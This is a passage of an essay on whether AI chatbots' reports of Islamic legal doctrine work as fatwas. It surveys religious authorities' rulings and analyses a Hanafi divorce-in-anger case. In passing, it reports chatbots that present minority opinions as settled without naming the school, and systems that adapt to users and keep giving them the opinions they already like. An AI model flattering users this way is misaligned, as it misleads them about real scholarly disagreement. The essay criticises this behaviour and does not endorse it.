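With a duty, the reasoning is even shorter, since the follower need only think "I follow this school, it requires p, so I do p." If the bride has already accepted the first and third premises, she lacks only the second. Whoever supplies it in effect settles what she will do, and if he knows her, he knows this. It would then seem pointless for him to insist that he has only described Hanafi doctrine. Ibn Daqiq al-'Id's defence of transmission even depends on the questioner taking the report as God's command.

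The reply is that she supplied the first premise herself. The reporter did not tell her to follow the Hanafi school, and if she had been a Shafi'i, she could have believed his report and still thought her marriage void. Similarly, a railway clerk who tells a passenger when the last train leaves may determine when she sets out for the station, but he hasn't told her to travel.

The reply shows that the reporter has not claimed that the marriage is valid in God's eyes. He may still have given a fatwa, because a follower has to supply a premise of her own even when a mujtahid answers her. In *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, al-Nawawi quotes al-Sam'ani, an earlier Shafi'i, who held that hearing a mufti's answer is not enough to bind the questioner. She has to commit herself to it, and the view he preferred was that she is bound once she feels that it is sound. Ibn al-Salah was stricter and thought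 that if there is only one mufti, she must accept his answer whatever she feels about it. But if there are others and she can't tell that the first is the best of them, Ibn al-Salah too let her ask someone else. So a mujtahid's fatwa usually guides her only if she adds "I will follow this mufti." If needing that premise meant that she had not been given a ruling, muftis would hardly ever have given rulings, except in towns with only one mufti.

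A more useful question is which premises the answerer has supplied, because he is responsible for those. If he says only what the Hanafi school holds, he is responsible for the second premise. If he says "Your marriage is valid", he has supplied the third as well. If he assumed that she was a Hanafi because of where she lives, he has also supplied the first, and he can't defend himself by saying that she chose the school.

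He also has to take more care over the second premise when he knows what she will do with it. If the clerk forgets to mention that the last train doesn't run on Sundays, a passenger may spend the night at the station, while a student of timetables will only have a slightly inaccurate note. A mufti who leaves out the condition about a suitable match makes the same kind of mistake, but the consequences for the bride are worse.

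A questioner can make clear that the first premise is hers by asking "What does the Hanafi school hold?" instead of "Is my marriage valid?" Al-Nawawi thought this was bad manners. He says a questioner should not point in a mufti's face or ask him "What is the madhhab of your imam?" He does not explain why. Perhaps the question implies that the mufti only repeats another man's opinions, although most muftis do just that by Ibn al-Humam's account.

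## Whether an AI system's report works as a fatwa

It isn't rude to ask a chatbot which school it is answering from. If most muftis only relay rulings, a chatbot that relays them accurately seems to be doing their job. Religious authorities in several countries disagree, but they don't all forbid the same thing.

### What the authorities forbid

Their statements concern three acts: an AI system producing a ruling, a believer relying on it, and someone using the system to find jurists' existing rulings. Strictly speaking, an authority cannot forbid a machine to produce a ruling, because Islamic law places duties only on people. It can only deny that the machine's answer is a fatwa, or forbid people to treat it as one.

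The fullest ruling is *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, from Dar Al-Ifta, Egypt's state fatwa institution. Dar Al-Ifta dates the Arabic original, *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, to 22 September 2025. The questioner wrote that he often asked AI applications for rulings on matters in his own life.

The muftis start from the principle that using AI is permissible in itself and that the ruling on a particular use depends on its purpose. They say a mufti must, among other things, be a legally accountable Muslim, trustworthy and able to derive rulings. They say experience shows that AI answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, and that no sound method produces them. They add al-Qarafi's point that a ruling based on custom changes when the custom does. They conclude that a Muslim may not rely on AI applications to obtain a fatwa, because no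 current application can allow for time, place and circumstances as flexibly as a trained mufti.

This reasoning combines a permanent objection, that a program can't be a legally accountable Muslim, with a temporary one, that current applications don't answer as well as a trained mufti. The conclusion depends on the temporary one. If applications became as good as a trained mufti, Dar Al-Ifta would have to say whether the permanent objection is enough by itself. The requirement that a mufti be able to derive rulings is a weak objection here, since by Ibn al-Humam's account most human muftis don't meet it either.

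The ruling doesn't address looking things up, but Egypt's Grand Mufti, ‘Ayyad, does. In *Resolving Family Issues*, he distinguishes getting information from seeking authoritative guidance. He thinks AI can properly help people find sources, explore scholars' different opinions and formulate a question to take to a scholar. According to Veto's *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء (فيديو)* (2026), one of his advisers, Mustafa Abdel Karim, said on television in July 2026 that even if an AI system transmits the jurists' opinions correctly, that does not make it fit to weigh them or to issue a fatwa. So he accepts that an AI system's report of doctrine can be true but denies that this makes it a fatwa.

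Dar Al-Ifta has also forbidden people to rely "independently or entirely" on AI-generated interpretations of the Qur'an (Aaj News, *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible*, 2026). According to iAfrica, it directed them to recognised commentaries and qualified scholars instead. The wording seems to allow someone to use a chatbot to find out which commentator discussed a verse and then read the commentary, since that isn't relying entirely on AI.

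Jordan's Ifta Department appears to be stricter about who may look things up. Alanbat News' *Jordanian Islamic Authority Warns Against AI-Driven Religious Edicts* reports that the department told people not to use AI or social media as a primary source of fatwas. It said specialists and researchers may use AI for reference, but did not extend this to the public. Writers on the department's own website are more permissive. Za`atreh (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Drafting Religious Edicts (Fatwas)*, counts it as an advantage that ordinary people can find existing fatwas more easily, though he wants them to check what they find with scholars.

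The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists belonging to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, discussed AI in Doha in May 2025. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits developing and using AI by default, subject to six conditions that require, among other things, a lawful purpose, honesty, proper documentation and transparency. The resolution does not mention fatwas, so it supports neither side on whether an AI system's report works as one.

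The Turkish and Indonesian statements carry less official weight. Yeni Akit's *"Dijital müftü" fitnesine dikkat* reports that İttihadul Ulema, a Turkish union of scholars and religious schools separate from the state's religious directorate, declared it impermissible to accept AI as a mufti or an authority. The union also warned against acting on information that no scholar has checked. *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* (Layli, 2026) reports that Muchlis Hanafi, a director in Indonesia's Ministry of Religious Affairs, said people must still go to scholars and authorised institutions for a legal ruling or a fatwa. He also wants young people to learn to tell sound religious information from unsound, which assumes that they will keep looking for it online.

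Most of these authorities would probably accept the rule in *Is it permissible to ask religious questions to artificial intelligence?*, a reply on the question-and-answer site Questions on Islam. A Muslim may ask AI questions to learn, but may not act on the answer as if it were a fatwa. The rule is easy to apply to a student writing an essay, but harder to apply to a Hanafi bride who asks whether her marriage is valid. She may learn that her school counts it as valid, and she already accepts everything else she needs to act on that answer.

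### The case that it is not a fatwa

Islamic law requires a mufti to answer for his fatwas, and nobody can hold a program to account before God. Farhan, a mufti writing in his own name on the Jordanian department's site, makes this the first of three obstacles in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He says AI is not legally accountable and is not even a living being. Ahmad (2026) says in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* that responsibility instead spreads across developers, institutions and the people who chose the data, and that a user who gets a bad answer may have nobody to complain to.

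Farhan's second obstacle is that a mufti has to understand people and their customs. The Bengali newspaper Prothom Alo illustrates this with a hadith in which two men separately asked the Prophet whether they could kiss their wives while fasting. He allowed the first, who was old, and refused the second, who was young. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Mufti*, Khadmi compares an AI system to a cash machine, which pays out regardless of where the money came from or what the customer will do with it.

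This argument is weaker than the one about accountability. A chatbot can ask a man's age, and a mufti who answers by letter can't see his questioner either. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta takes questions through a phone app called FatwaPro. Its *E-Fatwa in the AI Age* counts 6,740 fatwas from the service, 3,470 of them in 2024. Many of the users live in the United States, Britain and Southeast Asia. If a fatwa could only come from someone who had met the questioner and knew local customs at first hand, many of these fatwas would not qualify. The complaint may still be fair against a chatbot that answers without asking anything.

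The third obstacle is spiritual. Farhan believes that God helps a pious mufti to see the right answer, and asks how such help could reach a lifeless machine. An atheist will not be persuaded that this explains why fatwas are accurate, but he can report that some jurists think divine help is part of what a fatwa is.

Together these arguments make a strong case that an AI answer is not a fatwa in the full sense, but they don't show that it is false or useless as a report. The atheist historian who told the bride about Hanafi doctrine wasn't a mufti either, and Farhan himself lets muftis use AI to search the schools' opinions, much as they would a book.

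### The case that it works as one

A system's answer can have the effect of a fatwa even if jurists refuse to call it one. Khadmi, a professor of Islamic law at Qatar University, put a man's question to ChatGPT. The man had sworn three times that his wife would be divorced if she did a certain thing, meaning only to threaten her. Then he swore a fourth time, meaning to divorce her. According to ChatGPT's reply, which began "In your case", the threats did not count, but the fourth oath "is considered a valid divorce". It ended with a recommendation to consult a competent jurist.

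This reply has the form of a ruling because it applies the law to one man and tells him that he is divorced. The recommendation at the end makes clear that ChatGPT is not claiming a jurist's authority, but it doesn't withdraw the answer. ‘Ayyad worries that someone who gets such an answer about a marriage may act on it immediately and break up a family. A husband who moves out that evening has treated the answer as a fatwa, despite the recommendation.

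‘Ayyad does not give figures for how often this happens. Dar Al-Ifta's questioner said that he often used AI in this way, but he is one person, and he then asked a mufti about it. Hakim and Shamsuddin surveyed 83 Muslim students at the International Islamic University Malaysia about using ChatGPT. A survey of that size can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is among Muslims in general, particularly as students at an Islamic university can easily find a scholar to ask.

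Surveys also tend to record whether people use or trust a chatbot, rather than what they do afterwards, which is what matters here. A more informative study would have a chatbot give the same accurate ruling to two groups of Hanafis, telling one "The Hanafi school holds that such a divorce counts" and the other "You are divorced". It would then compare how many in each group would act on the ruling without asking anyone else. If the groups behaved alike, naming the school would make little difference to believers, though it would still matter to logicians and developers. A third group could receive the ruling from a mufti, to show whether people take a chatbot's word as they would take his.

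### One answer where jurists give several

Ahmad is mainly concerned that most Islamic chatbots are built to produce a single fluent reply, which makes legitimate disagreement among jurists look like consensus. They can present a made-up ruling, a weakly attested hadith and a respectable but contested opinion in the same confident prose. Prothom Alo gives the example of a special supplication in the dawn prayer, which some schools recommend and others don't include. A worshipper who reads that only one practice is correct may conclude that everyone at a nearby mosque is praying wrongly.

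A mufti also gives a single answer, as al-Nawawi required, but people usually know which school he follows and can ask him if they don't. A chatbot's answer may come from any school or from several at once. Za`atreh warns that AI may mix the principles of different schools and fail to recognise which opinions within a school are weak. ‘Ayyad fears that it will combine opinions into a conclusion no qualified scholar would accept, as the man with the nosebleed did with a Hanafi and a Shafi'i ruling.

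ChatGPT's reply about the oaths shows how much a reader can miss when an answer doesn't name its school. In Hanafi doctrine, a conditional divorce takes effect when the condition is met. By the usual account, the four schools make no exception for a husband who only wanted to threaten his wife. That exception is associated with Ibn Taymiyya, and some modern family codes have adopted it. ChatGPT gave the man this minority position on his first three oaths without saying whose it was.

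If his wife had done the forbidden thing after each of those oaths, the majority of jurists would say that the marriage had ended for good before he swore the fourth. The man's message leaves it unclear whether she had. ChatGPT told him that he was divorced without asking about this or whether the condition of the fourth oath had been met.

Asking again may not reveal the disagreement either. Khadmi asked ChatGPT twice whether a Muslim woman may marry a non-Muslim man. The first reply opened with jurists who allow it if he is a Jew or a Christian. The second said that she may generally marry only a Muslim and that most schools forbid anything else. Both mentioned a difference of opinion, but a woman who asked only once would have had a very different idea of how much support each side has, depending on which reply she got. Ahmad adds that systems which adapt to their users may keep giving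 people the opinions they already like. Jurists criticise deliberately seeking out the easiest ruling on every question, but a user of such a system could end up with those rulings without choosing to.

### Vetted collections and general chatbots

Some religious institutions avoid these problems by restricting what their systems can answer. Ahmad lists a chatbot from the United Arab Emirates' fatwa council that answers common questions from a fixed, authoritative collection. Dubai's earlier Virtual Ifta, which started in 2019, also handled a fixed set of questions. *Chat GPMufti*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the government dropped it within two years as its interest moved to business uses of AI. iAfrica reports that the Manara robot at the Grand Mosque in Mecca answers pilgrims in several languages and connects them to a senior cleric by video when a question is complex.

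In a vetted collection, each answer has a qualified human author who remains responsible for it. That meets the objection about accountability, except that a person or a system still has to match the question to the right answer. Jamia Ashrafia's muftis made a matching mistake when they gave a farmer in Peshawar the tax rate for irrigated land in the Punjab. A system that retrieved their answer for the next farmer in Peshawar would quote doctrine correctly but mislead him. Deciding when to hand a question to a person also requires judging which questions are hard. An institution can simplify that decision by sending every question about divorce to a person, though some people would then have to wait for easy answers.

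General chatbots such as ChatGPT answer almost anything, while tools such as Usul.ai search a library and cite what they find. One researcher at ZMO, a Berlin institute, compared Usul.ai with three general chatbots on three questions, one of them about the scope of Hanafi rulings. Usul.ai did best overall, while the general chatbots tended to over-generalise and cite poorly. Three questions are too few to rank the systems, but we'd expect this result.

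A tool that cites a famous book can meet Ibn al-Humam's test for passing on a mujtahid's opinion. Ahmad Kutty, a scholar answering for About Islam (2025), bases his caution about AI on the chain of transmission and wants people to check AI rulings against reputable sources. Users can do this when the tool gives the book and page. If it quotes the passage accurately, the user is relying on al-Marghinani or Ibn Abidin, and the tool has served as an index. She still needs to know whether the passage states the school's relied-upon position.

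Developers also decide how to present a system to users. According to Ahmad, SheikhGPT plays a virtual scholar who gives rulings, whereas ChatILM, from the website IslamiCity, presents its answers as something other than fatwas. SheikhGPT's presentation encourages users to rely on it in the way the authorities forbid, even if both systems draw on the same texts.

The honesty rule for Claude that Anthropic illustrates with tarot requires the context to make the framework clear. "What does the Hanafi school hold about divorce in anger?" meets that condition, but "Am I still married?" may not. If the user has mentioned a waiting period and an imam, the context points to Islamic law but not to a particular school, and the schools may answer differently. He might also be asking about the law of his country. So the rule doesn't justify Claude in leaving out the school when the user hasn't named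 one, and it fits Ahmad's recommendation that chatbots label the school behind each answer.

An answer that meets this rule can still work as a fatwa, since an honest statement of Hanafi doctrine can lead a husband to move out of his house. Anthropic's separate concern about harm is a reason to take more care with questions about divorce than with questions about tarot.

### Words said in anger

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he follows the Hanafi school. Last night, during the worst argument of his marriage, he shouted "You are divorced" at his wife. He remembers saying it but says he was beside himself. He asks whether the marriage is over.

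By the usual account, plain words of divorce count in Hanafi doctrine even if the husband didn't intend a divorce, and ordinary anger is no excuse. Ibn Abidin discussed men whose anger goes further. He would not hold a man to his words if what he said and did was for the most part disordered and out of character, even if he knew what he was saying. After a first or second plain divorce, the husband can take his wife back during her waiting period, but a third is final. A chatbot might answer in five sentences:

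| Sentence in the answer | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| In the Hanafi school, "You are divorced" counts even if the husband did not mean it. | The school's books |
| It does not count if anger had left his words and actions mostly disordered. | The school's books, and the choice of Ibn Abidin as the guide to them |
| You remember what you said, so you were in control of yourself. | A judgment about this man |
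| You have therefore divorced your wife. | The judgment about him, and his account of the evening |
| You can take her back before her waiting period ends. | An assumption that he has not divorced her twice before |

The shift from reporting to ruling comes at the third sentence and is easy to miss, because that sentence contains no legal term and looks like a remark about memory. It is also a poor argument, since by Ibn Abidin's test a man may know what he is saying and still not be bound by it. Naming the Hanafi school at the start doesn't turn the last three sentences into reports, because no Hanafi book covers what happened to this man that evening.

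The chatbot could stop after the second sentence. The man would then have to decide for himself how disordered he was, and if he wants to stay married, he has a motive to remember himself as more disordered than he was. His wife may remember it differently. Za`atreh says a divorce ruling requires dialogue with the people involved, close attention to the wording and some sense of their emotional state.

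A chatbot can ask about much of this too, including his exact words, how often he said them, what else he did that night, and whether he had divorced her before. The questions would make its conclusion more accurate, but they would not make it more of a report. A system that investigates the man's case and gives him a result has done what a mufti does, but without a mufti's responsibility for the outcome.

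The chatbot could instead ask him the same questions, explain that a mufti will need the answers, and help him write them down while he still remembers them. ‘Ayyad approves of using AI to prepare a question for a scholar, and the man could include the first two sentences of the answer as background. But he may have to wait until morning for a mufti, and his wife is in the next room. If he asks the chatbot whether he may behave as her husband until then, advice to keep apart for the night would probably be sensible, but the chatbot would still be telling him what to do.
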